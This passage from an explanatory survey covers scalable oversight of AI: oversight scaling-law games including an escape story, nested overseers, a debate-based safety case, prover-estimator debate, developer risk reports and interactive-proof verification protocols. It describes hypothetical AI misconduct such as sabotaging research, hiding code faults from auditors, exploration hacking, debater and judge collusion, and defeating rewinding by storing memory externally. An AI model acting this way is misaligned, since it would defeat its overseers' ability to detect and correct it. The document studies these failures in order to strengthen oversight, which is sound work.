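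The two slopes matter because both sides improve. Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. If every 100 points of general progress add 50 points to the overseer's skill and 150 to the opponent's, the advantage disappears once both models have progressed by 200 points. The opponent also gains faster in code auditing, while the other three games favour the overseer more as models improve.

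### When a chain of overseers helps

A developer can also use *nested oversight* to divide a large capability gap into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Each overseer has an easier job, but every step has to succeed.

Engels and colleagues calculated when this is worthwhile. In their simplest case, each extra point of general rating adds one point of skill in both roles. Let D be the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final model. Let A be the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides have the same general rating. With n equal steps, each overseer faces a model that is D/n points more capable, so its deficit in the game is D/n − A. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

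[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n

The table applies this formula to a gap of 800 points. In one game the overseer has an advantage of 400 points, and in the other it has none.

| Steps | One step, advantage of 400 | Whole chain | One step, no advantage | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 36% | 0.03% |

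Four steps are best when the overseer has the advantage. With more steps, each one gets only slightly easier, and the extra chances to fail outweigh that gain. Without the advantage, the overseer wins less than half the time however small the step is, and each additional step lowers the overall chance of success. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is always best in this case.

If the overseer's advantage is very large, each step rarely fails, and the chain's chance of failure is roughly the number of steps times the chance of failure at each one:

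n × 10^((D/n − A)/400)

This is smallest when n = D × ln 10 / 400, or about one step for every 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 steps, and a direct calculation gives nine.

The best number of steps changes when skill rises at different rates in the two roles. In the three games where the overseer gains more from general ability than the overseen model does, its advantage grows along the chain, so a larger gap justifies more steps. In code auditing the advantage shrinks, so two steps are best for a certain range of gaps and a single step is best beyond that. A chain also doesn't help if the first overseer's skill has levelled off, because a more capable overseer would do no better.

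### Success at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues then applied the calculation to the lines they had fitted for the four games. For a gap of 400 points in general rating, they projected these rates of success:

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Code auditing | 10.0% |
| Escape story | 9.4% |

These rates are for the best number of steps, so they already include any benefit from a chain. Debate looks by far the safest because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. At the debate rate, the overseer can barely tell who is right.

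Oversight succeeded least often in the escape story, even though only the monitor improved with general ability. Gaining more from general ability than the overseen model does is not enough if weak overseers start far behind.

Oversight succeeds less often when the gap between the models is larger. The blog post *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* puts the chance of success near zero at a gap of about 1,000 points. In the later version of the paper, which has the same title, the success rate for debate instead levels off near 50%, the rate for guessing.

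The researchers compare these figures with safety limits in other industries. US nuclear reactors, for example, must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. To lose only one game in 10,000, an overseer would need a game rating 1,600 points higher than its opponent's.

The requirement is stricter when oversight has to succeed repeatedly. Suppose a developer has to oversee each new generation of models, and one failure means losing control permanently. If each attempt has a chance p of failing, the chance of still having control after k attempts is (1 − p)^k. This falls below half at the seventh attempt if p is 10%, and at the 69th if p is 1%.

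### How far to trust the projections

Testing an overseer against an opponent that is trying to win comes closer to measuring worst-case performance than an average preference score does. But the researchers only told their models to play the adversary and did not train them to win, partly because outside researchers could not retrain many of the models. A trained opponent might have found weaknesses in these overseers, as one did in the Go program KataGo, so the win rates are not worst-case bounds.

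The overseers had no special training either. A developer could train one to audit code, give it testing tools, or let it ask a person for help, and any of these might raise its success rate.

The 400-point figures also go beyond the data, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart. The figures are based on the assumption that the fitted lines continue without levelling off, although levelling off is part of the paper's own theory.

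In code auditing, even the strongest models beat the weakest overseers only about half the time. More capable models won more often because they more often produced a working program with a hidden fault, but their faults were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. If that held, the overseen model's rating would level off once it could produce such a program nearly every time, and the 10.0% projection would be too pessimistic. But the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and a real attack could involve several files. More capable models might be better at hiding faults spread across files.

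The escape story is less realistic because a model that can describe an escape may not be able to carry one out, and because the result depends on the narrator's judgement.

The calculation for chains multiplies the chances of success at each step, which assumes that the steps are independent, but an error at one step could make errors at later steps more or less likely. The calculation also assumes that a model can be trusted once its overseer has won the game. If an auditor wins by catching a coding model hiding a fault, the developer has learned that the coding model should not audit other models. Someone still has to correct the coding model and confirm that the correction worked, and the games do not test either.

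### What a 400-point gap measures

The rating for general ability is also an imperfect measure, because people voting on chat replies may hardly notice an improvement that makes a large difference to finding or hiding a fault in code. Arena (2026), as the website is now called, describes its text ranking as a comparison of models "at everyday chat". In late November 2026, the top 15 entries were within 34 points of each other, and Claude Fable 5.2 was one point behind Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same company.

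By this measure, 400 points is a very wide gap. The leader, a version of Gemini 4, had 1,527 points, which was 222 more than Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305. If a developer used a slightly older leading model as the overseer, the gap in chat ratings would be much smaller than 400 points, but the gap in the abilities that matter for oversight might not be.

Critics have also argued that companies can inflate their ratings by testing many versions before release. Arena replied that the effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as votes accumulate. If so, it matters little for a gap of 400 points. A more serious concern is that chat preferences may be a poor measure of a model's ability to oversee another.

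### Related evidence

A stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch even when the model is not trying to deceive anyone. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had language models check each other's answers in three subject areas. Nearly all the checkers missed more errors when a more capable model had written the answer. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot, while strong models' wrong answers tended to be internally consistent. This supports the general direction of Engels and colleagues' results, but not their specific percentages.

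Detecting a model's misbehavior may not be enough to prevent harm. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment that builds on this work, had models negotiate over a used car. The seller knew that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to fix, but was instructed to hide this. A small monitor read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when it detected concealment. Buyers with a monitor walked away more often, but weaker buyers often accepted bad deals even after a warning. The overseer in the code-auditing game wins as soon as it reports the fault, but a real developer also needs someone who can respond well to the report.

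Newer work on debate suggests that its success depends on more than the judge's general ability. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Carro and colleagues, whose AI judges gained little from debate on average, also tested whether several judges could outperform one. With human judges, a weighted vote raised accuracy from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. No way of combining the AI judges' verdicts improved accuracy significantly, and adding more AI judges did not help.

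When AI judges discussed the debate in non-diverse panels, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. This happened even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, so a developer who cannot find a stronger overseer may gain more from adding a different model than from adding another copy of the same one.

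## A safety case built on debate training

A developer can't tell from the win rates that Engels and colleagues measured whether a particular system is safe for a particular job. Engineers in other industries answer that question with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They write down every claim the conclusion depends on, so critics can see which claims lack support.

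In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute worked out how such an argument might go for a model trained by debate. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. The conclusion would be that the model won't, on its own initiative, take actions that could lead to egregious harm, even though it is capable of them. That rests on four claims:

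1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays the game well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the model.
4. The remaining mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm in the place where the model works.

### A research agent in a sealed data centre

The company in the sketch uses a slightly superhuman model for AI research. The main danger is that the model might sabotage the research, for example by faking an experiment so that the company trusts a safety technique that doesn't work.

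One copy of the model, the oracle, discusses research plans with staff. It can't run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. Another copy works as an agent in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send the agent a question, and it spends about 12 hours on work that would take a person one or two weeks. The agent sends back a document resembling a research paper, and staff then reset the data centre.

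The agent can therefore affect the outside world only through what leaves the data centre, or by escaping. Staff ask it only technical questions, because Buhl and colleagues expect human judges to make fewer systematic errors on those than on questions about values. Buhl and colleagues analyse only one danger in detail, the sabotage of papers. Malicious code, escape and manipulation of staff by the oracle would each need a separate argument.

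### From winning debates to correct answers

Nobody can check most of the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that would take far too long to run. It would write out every possible argument and counterargument, and ask a judge about every point where a line of argument ends. If each claim splits into ten smaller ones, and the splitting repeats through five levels, the judge would have to assess 100,000 such points.

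A debate follows only one path through this tree, and the judge rules only on the small dispute at the end. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. A critic claims that a function returns the wrong value. The solver traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a software library. The solver cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can quickly settle which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the code.

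If both players are skilled, they should steer the debate towards the point that decides the question, so the result of one path is evidence about the whole tree. The players have reached an *equilibrium* when neither could win more by changing policy. Buhl and colleagues would need a proof that the answers in any near-equilibrium almost match those from examining the whole tree, and separate evidence that examining the whole tree finds the truth. Together these would limit the share of wrong answers to a small number, ε′. The limit can't be zero, because training only gets close to an equilibrium and judges make mistakes.

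Nobody has established a value for ε′. Even at its best, the debate-trained policy in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues got about a quarter of the test problems wrong.

The claim that training reaches an equilibrium also needs support. Developers can see that training has settled when the rewards stop rising, but a large change might still improve the result even if no small change does. Efficient methods can find an equilibrium in much simpler games, whose strategies fit in a table. Buhl and colleagues call this weak evidence because a language model's strategies don't. They also assume that the model can't deliberately steer its own training by working out how each update will change it, an assumption they consider reasonable only because the model is not extremely superhuman.

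### Keeping the limit once the model is in use

A model that behaved well in training may behave differently afterwards, either because the work is unfamiliar or because its good behaviour was deceptive. Buhl and colleagues would therefore never stop training it. Every answer from the oracle and every action by the agent prompts a debate on a question such as whether this was the right next step. The company retrains the model after every *k* steps, with the same rewards as before.

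Christiano's formula for low-stakes settings assumed perfect scoring. Buhl and colleagues add a term for errors in the scoring, which gives a total loss of roughly

ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T

As before, ρ is the most that one decision can cost and T is the number of decisions. In the earlier example, with a $100 maximum and a delay of ten decisions, the first term was $1 million over a million decisions and $10 million over 100 million. If ε′ is 1%, scoring errors can add $1 million over a million decisions and $100 million over 100 million.

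The cost of scoring errors stays at $1 per decision however long training continues, unlike the cost of delay. Continued training can stop the error rate from drifting upwards, but it can't correct mistakes that the debates miss.

### How many bad actions sabotage takes

Since nobody knows which errors will get past the judge, Buhl and colleagues assume that the model uses all of them to do as much harm as possible. This makes the argument much stronger than one based on average accuracy. They then try to show that sabotage would take more bad actions than the model could get away with in a single run.

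One obstacle for a saboteur is a final check on the paper. The company trains a copy of the model as a checker, holds several debates about whether the paper contains false claims, and uses the paper only if it passes every debate. Suppose a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate. If the debates are independent, its chance of passing five is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. A sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all five 77% of the time. But if the paper contains the kind of error that the judge always misses, more debates won't help, because the error will get through all of them.

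The company also needs to know how many bad actions the agent can take along the way. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. The agent then averages one bad action per run, and if bad actions occur independently, about one run in nine million will contain ten or more.

A saboteur would concentrate its bad actions in a few runs. It could behave perfectly in 90 runs out of 100 and take ten bad actions in each of the others. The average would still be one bad action per run, but sabotage would succeed in one run out of ten. The company therefore needs a limit on the number of bad actions in each run, which is harder to establish than a low average. Retraining during the run helps only if the judge notices some of the bad actions before the saboteur has taken the rest.

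Buhl and colleagues list other ways this step could fail. Continued training may make the model more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions. A paper may mislead its readers without containing a false statement. The model might interfere with the resets, allowing its errors to build up from one run to the next. Copies of the model might coordinate without exchanging messages, because they reason the same way and can predict each other's actions.

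### The judge at the end of the path

A model that imitates human judges decides most of the debates, so the safety argument depends on both the people's judgment and how well the model imitates it. The danger comes from systematic mistakes, such as favoring arguments that fit the judge's existing beliefs. The company could measure people's mistakes on mathematics problems, where it knows the answers, but judges who do well on those may do worse on research plans. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

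The form of the debate also causes problems. Some truths are hard to argue for step by step because people know them only from long experience, which makes debate less useful. It is more dangerous if a debater can make a false claim look well supported, for instance by using a word in two senses. A coding agent might show in one branch that a change is "safe" because it passes the tests, then use "safe" in another branch to mean that the change can't leak customer data. A judge who sees only the end of one branch won't notice the switch. Some versions of debate prevent this by letting one side cross-examine the other about its earlier statements, but the version Buhl and colleagues have in mind does not.

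### Debaters that hold back

The whole argument depends on both players trying to win. In the sketch they are copies of the same model, but their opposed rewards give them no reason to cooperate. However, training can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries, so if the critic never raises the objection that would expose a certain kind of sabotage, training cannot reward that objection.

Researchers call this *exploration hacking*, and it would let the two players collude without ever communicating. A model with a harmful goal would have that goal in both roles. As the solver it could propose the sabotage, and as the critic it could attack something else. Suppose it raises the decisive objection only once in a million debates. In 100,000 debates, the chance that training sees the objection even once is

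1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 10%

Rewards would level off and the debates would look reasonable, just as they would at a real equilibrium.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up substantial rewards. They think this is easier to establish than the absence of scheming, because reward, unlike scheming, is well defined. They don't yet know how to get such a guarantee, and call this a major gap.

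Their early ideas include training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. A company could also let a trusted model attempt each debate many times and use the best attempt to estimate what the main model should be able to achieve. It could look for signs of unexplored strategies in the main model's internal structure, or build models that deliberately hold back and test which training methods stop them from doing so.

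Another idea is to freeze the prover, the player defending the answer, and keep training its opponent. If the prover's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't relying on a hidden weakness. However, an opponent that was also holding back would produce the same reassuring result.

The simulated judge could also collude with the model in training by misreporting what people would decide. Buhl and colleagues hope to rule this out by using a judge too weak to plan such a deception, since imitating people doesn't require superhuman ability. The agent and the oracle could also coordinate in secret, and ruling that out would need another argument.

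### Flaws that are too costly to find

Even a critic that plays as well as it can may lose to a dishonest solver. Suppose the solver claims that a program is secure because each of its 100 components is secure, when exactly one isn't. Both players know that one is faulty, but neither has enough computing power to find it. Under the older rules, the critic has to say which component is faulty, so it can only guess, and the solver wins 99 times out of 100.

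This is an *obfuscated argument*, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments with human debaters. One earlier remedy requires the solver to write out its complete argument in a form that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which would lose most of the efficiency that makes debate attractive.

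Their own remedy, *prover-estimator debate*, does not require the critic to find the flaw. The *prover* breaks its claim into subclaims, and the *estimator* estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until the dispute is small enough for a person to judge.

In the example, the estimator can give each component a 99% chance of being secure. In a simplified version of the scoring, a prover that bets on one of them gains 0.01 if it is secure and loses 0.99 if it isn't. On average it gains

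0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The prover can gain only if it knows something about a particular component that the estimator's estimate doesn't reflect. If neither player can find the flaw, the prover has no basis for betting against any of the estimates, and its argument fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's. They also proved that an honest prover can win if it has an argument whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities change slightly, a property they call *stability*.

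The example of the 100 components shows why an honest prover needs it. Suppose all of them are secure, but the estimator gives each one a 99% chance of being secure. No single estimate is far wrong, so the prover has little to attack. Yet if the doubts were independent, the chance that all 100 are secure would be only 0.99^100, or about 37%. The prover would do better with a set of 100 overlapping tests, any 90 of which would be convincing, because a 1% doubt about each test would then hardly matter.

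The protocol rejects a true claim that has no stable argument, because it can't distinguish an unstable argument from a false one. Instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. It is unknown how often research questions have stable arguments, and Buhl and colleagues left blank the space for evidence on this.

They wrote their sketch before the protocol was published, expecting a proof to fill one of its gaps. The first version of that proof had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own, instead of its probability given the other subclaims.

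### A first attempt to train the players

The proofs show that good strategies exist, but not that training will find them. In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long reading passages. Stronger commercial models judged the final subclaims. The estimator learned from these verdicts after every round, but the prover learned only after every fifth round, so it had 20 updates in a run of 100 rounds.

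| What the theory needs | What Guan and Hou observed |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | No steady improvement; in a sample debate, every estimate was close to 50% |
| Each subclaim bears on the claim above it | Subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
| The prover finds and exploits the estimator's mistakes | The prover hardly changed, and its average reward stayed near or below zero |
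| Verdicts on the final subclaims are reliable | Verdicts were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou attribute the failures to a mismatch between what the game rewards and what models can learn from this kind of training, and say that scale is not the only cause. Their experiment can't establish that, because it used small models, shallow debates and limited computing power, all of which they list among its limitations. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. Their abstract also describes players that learned to exploit the estimator, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed from its starting point.

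They didn't measure obfuscation, and they say their results don't refute the theory. The experiment is better evidence about the first claim in the safety case, that training teaches the model to play well. A developer would have to show this for its own model. Kenton and colleagues had more success with a much larger policy, but their debates had a single critique and sometimes a rebuttal, so the experiment didn't test the step-by-step narrowing that the proofs rely on.

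### Stretching the argument to high stakes

Buhl and colleagues have two main ideas for high-stakes settings, where retraining after a mistake comes too late, but they are "far from confident" in either.

One option is for the model to propose many candidate actions, debate them, and learn from the results before it acts. This might keep the error rate steady without waiting for real mistakes. It would only partly prevent harm, because a single bad proposal could still win approval. Generating more candidates also gives the model more chances to produce one that fools the judge.

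The other idea is to reuse the evidence for good training. A method for finding situations where a model behaves badly, developed to detect exploration hacking, might also help the company create training data that closely resembles real use. Buhl and colleagues add that a proved limit on errors should make people more confident that the model is aligned in general, and that human judges may be less likely to miss the most severe errors. The last point seems weakest against a model trying to do harm, since it would look for the severe errors that people miss.

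Some important work may not need this extension. The first systems able to automate safety research could perhaps do it in a low-stakes setting like the sealed data centre, and help make later systems safe for riskier uses.

### What a developer claimed in 2026

Developers already publish arguments about the safety of real models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. The company's previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

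The report resembles a safety case. It breaks its conclusion into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. Anthropic supports these claims with tests, experience with earlier models, and monitoring. It acknowledges that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

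METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

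The review was fairly brief and was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review, but did neither.

A safety argument that relies on models' limited capabilities stops working as models improve. In November, after an assessment with much greater access to Anthropic's data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low in this area too. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research, which is the work Buhl and colleagues have in mind.

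In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Yet they write that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production.

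### Can better supervision make AI safe?

Geoffrey Irving helped invent debate in 2018 and worked on both the safety case and prover-estimator debate. In August 2026 he argued in public with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's opening position was that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superhuman AI (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving raised his hand high when asked to show with it how much he disagreed.

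Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as techniques, so a better debate protocol wouldn't settle this disagreement. Even with a sound safety case, a company would have to gather the evidence honestly and hold back any system that failed.

Another objection is that using AI to vouch for AI is circular. If a company can't trust a model, it has no obvious reason to trust a second copy of that model as a critic. The best reply is that debate requires only that the critic tries to win and that the judge can check the final dispute, so nobody has to believe the critic. But the company must still trust the simulated judge, and it must trust that the debating models will be willing to explore during training. It may be able to justify trusting a judge that is too weak to deceive it. Nobody has a comparable justification for exploration yet, so the objection still has force.

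It applies more directly to a model that assesses itself. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment argument. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it adds little evidence that Claude can be trusted, because a misaligned model could also write a favourable review.

Christiano's view falls between Irving's and Yudkowsky's. In an interview published in November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves as they improve. That plan relies on AI systems doing honest safety research,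 which is the conclusion Buhl and colleagues are trying to support.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. Companies also rarely make structured claims that outsiders could verify or disprove. A published safety case would give outsiders claims to test, but Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong one from their sketch.

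## Protocols with a proved limit on error

Buhl and colleagues left the error rate of debate, ε′, as an unknown in their safety case. Since the 1980s, theoretical computer scientists have worked on a related problem: how someone with little computing power can check a claim by someone who has far more and may be lying. They have proved limits on how often their protocols accept a false claim.

### How a weak verifier checks a strong prover

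In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* makes a claim, and a *verifier* questions the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim. Suppose a woman tells her colour-blind friend that two balls, which look the same to him, are red and green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. She can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. If he accepts her claim only when she answers correctly in all 20 rounds, he accepts a false claim with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

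An interactive proof must be complete and sound. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. *Soundness* means that no prover, however clever, has more than a small, known probability of getting a false claim accepted. This is a worst-case bound because it comes from the verifier's random choices and holds whatever the prover's motives.

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that this approach works for a very wide range of problems, including some that may take exponentially long to solve. But his method needs an exact mathematical description of every step, and no such description exists for a step such as "ask a lawyer whether this clause is fair". Theorists treat such a step as an *oracle*, a black box that the verifier can question, using some resources each time, but can't look inside. (The model called the oracle in the safety case is something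 else.) In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that use a black box, and the black box that matters most for AI oversight is human judgement.

### What a second prover adds

Debate avoids this problem by adding a rival prover. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) showed that debate with perfect play can settle any question that Shamir's theorem covers, even if the judge can do only modest calculations.

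One example is counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below 2^30 (about a billion). The judge can check whether one number is prime but can't check a billion. Alice must also say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names a half she got wrong. Alice then splits that half the same way. After 30 splits, they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks.

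"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest player for 88.9% of the images. The figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess.

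In the 2018 theory, both debaters had unlimited computing power. In the *doubly-efficient debate* of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater writes out every step of the work, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the work, so a person might read only a few sentences of a very long contract.

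A fixed number can still be large. When people's judgements vary, the number needed grows with the square of how strongly the result responds to small shifts in those judgements. Even at a sensitivity of 1, the constants in the printed protocol call for

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

judgements. A tighter analysis would probably bring this down a long way. Later theory has concentrated on such costs. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a calculation with *s* elementary operations, the judge needs to read at most log *s* + 3 bits of the debate. For a billion operations, that is about 33 bits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also aims to solve many kinds of problem with few questions to the human judge.

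All of these results assume that one debater argues for the truth and can find the flaw in a false argument. They offer no protection if the debaters collude, or if a dishonest debater hides the flaw where its opponent can't find it.

### One prover, and a result that survives some errors

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) returns to a single prover to avoid relying on a truthful debater. It examines which tasks involving an oracle the prover can still handle.

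When a result depends on every answer, and no answer can be worked out from the others, the verifier has to check almost all of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule by testing randomly chosen requirements. If the schedule has 200 requirements and breaks one, the organiser must test 190 to have a 95% chance of finding the problem.

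Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering only *robust* tasks. A task is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers leaves the final result the same. To reach a false result, the prover must then give wrong answers to more than that fraction of the questions, and spot checks will probably find one. Chen and colleagues think this restriction is natural for human judgement. People make mistakes anyway, so a result that a few wrong answers could change doesn't mean much.

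### Rewinding the model

Their protocols still need much more work from the verifier than debate does. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces that work by using the fact that a developer can save an AI prover's exact state and return to it later, which isn't possible with a human prover.

Suppose the online shop wants to know whether a supplier has kept to its contract. A model answers 10,000 small questions about the delivery records, each of which a person could settle, and combines the answers by a fixed set of rules. It reports that the supplier has passed. In outline, the check works like this:

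1. The model records all its answers and every step of the calculation. It encodes the record so that changing one entry changes a large part of the whole. The record is too long to read, so the model keeps it, and the verifier saves the model's state.
2. The verifier asks for a few entries of the encoded record to check that the reported result follows from the recorded answers.
3. The verifier picks some of the 10,000 questions at random and asks for the model's recorded answers. People answer the same questions, and the verifier rejects the result if any answer differs.
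4. Before each request, the verifier restores the saved state, so the model has no memory of the other requests.

Without the last step, the model could make up each answer to fit the questions it had already heard. Rewinding prevents this because the saved state already determines the model's reply to every possible request, so the model has in effect committed to all 10,000 answers without sending them. Planning ahead or predicting what its other copies will say doesn't help the model, since the proof covers every fixed strategy.

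Most proof systems in practical use force this commitment with cryptography, which relies on unproven assumptions that AI research is putting under more scrutiny. Guan and colleagues cite AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain problems are. They also cite a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works if those results hold. Their protocol uses no cryptography, so its limit on error holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. When they rebuilt a leading cryptographic proof system to use rewinding, its prover ran about twice as fast.

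### How many answers to check

If a false result needs more than a share ε of wrong answers, the chance that *t* random checks all miss them is at most

(1 − ε)^t

With ε at 5% and 100 checks, this is 0.95^100, or just under 0.6%. The result is the same whether the model answered 10,000 questions or ten million. The table shows how many checks the formula requires.

| Share of answers that must be wrong | Checks for a 1% chance of missing them all | Checks for a one-in-a-trillion chance |
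|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13 | 78 |
| 5% | 90 | 539 |
| 1% | 459 | 2,750 |
| 0.01% | about 46,000 | about 276,000 |

A less robust task increases the number of checks far more than a demand for higher confidence does. Reducing the allowed chance of error from 1% to one in a trillion multiplies the number of checks by six, while reducing the share from 5% to 0.01% multiplies it by about 500. The checks on the calculation add a small error of their own, which the verifier can reduce by repeating them.

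### A test with 67 million questions

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a classifier like the one in the 2018 digit experiment, this time as the oracle. The task was to show the classifier many random six-pixel views of an image and report whether more than half of its answers named a particular digit. The smallest version used 256 views and the largest used 67 million.

The verifier needed about 76 answers from the classifier, regardless of the number of views, to keep the chance of accepting a false result below about one in a trillion. At a dollar per answer, checking the largest version would cost about $80 instead of $67 million.

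The savings in computing time were smaller. The verifier was slower than doing the whole task directly until there were about seven million views, and at 67 million it took an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as the task. These figures make the protocol look worse than it might be in practice, because the researchers had stored the classifier's answers in advance and looking one up took almost no time. With a slow oracle, the verifier would save time on much smaller tasks.

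The task strongly favoured the protocol. The researchers chose 50 images for which the majority was clear, and typically about 31% of the answers would have had to change before the result did. As they acknowledge, the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when a task combines the answers in a more complicated way, or when later questions depend on earlier answers, but the experiment included no such task. The researchers also ignored the resources needed to save and restore the prover's state, although a large model would have to copy its state before every request.

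### What the bound leaves out

Robustness is the hardest condition to meet, because many safety questions depend on a single fact. Suppose the shop's coding agent submits a program with 1,000 components, and people would judge all but one of them secure. The right verdict is "insecure", but the agent can reverse it by lying about that one component. A verifier that checks 100 components at random will miss the lie 90% of the time.

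Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust through redundancy, for example by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer, but simple repetition doesn't achieve this. If five people judge each of the 1,000 components, a liar can reverse the verdict on the insecure one by changing three answers out of 5,000, or 0.06%. With 101 people per component, the liar has to change 51 answers out of 101,000, or 0.05%. Asking more people protects against scattered human mistakes, but a liar can concentrate its false answers where they matter. Chen and colleagues list as open problems a precise theory of redundancy and which real oversight tasks are robust.

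The verifier must also be able to rewind all of the model's memory. If an agent can save a record in a file, a database or another program, it can recover what the verifier asked before the last rewind, and the guarantee no longer holds. The protocol therefore suits a model on an isolated machine better than an agent with access to the shop's systems.

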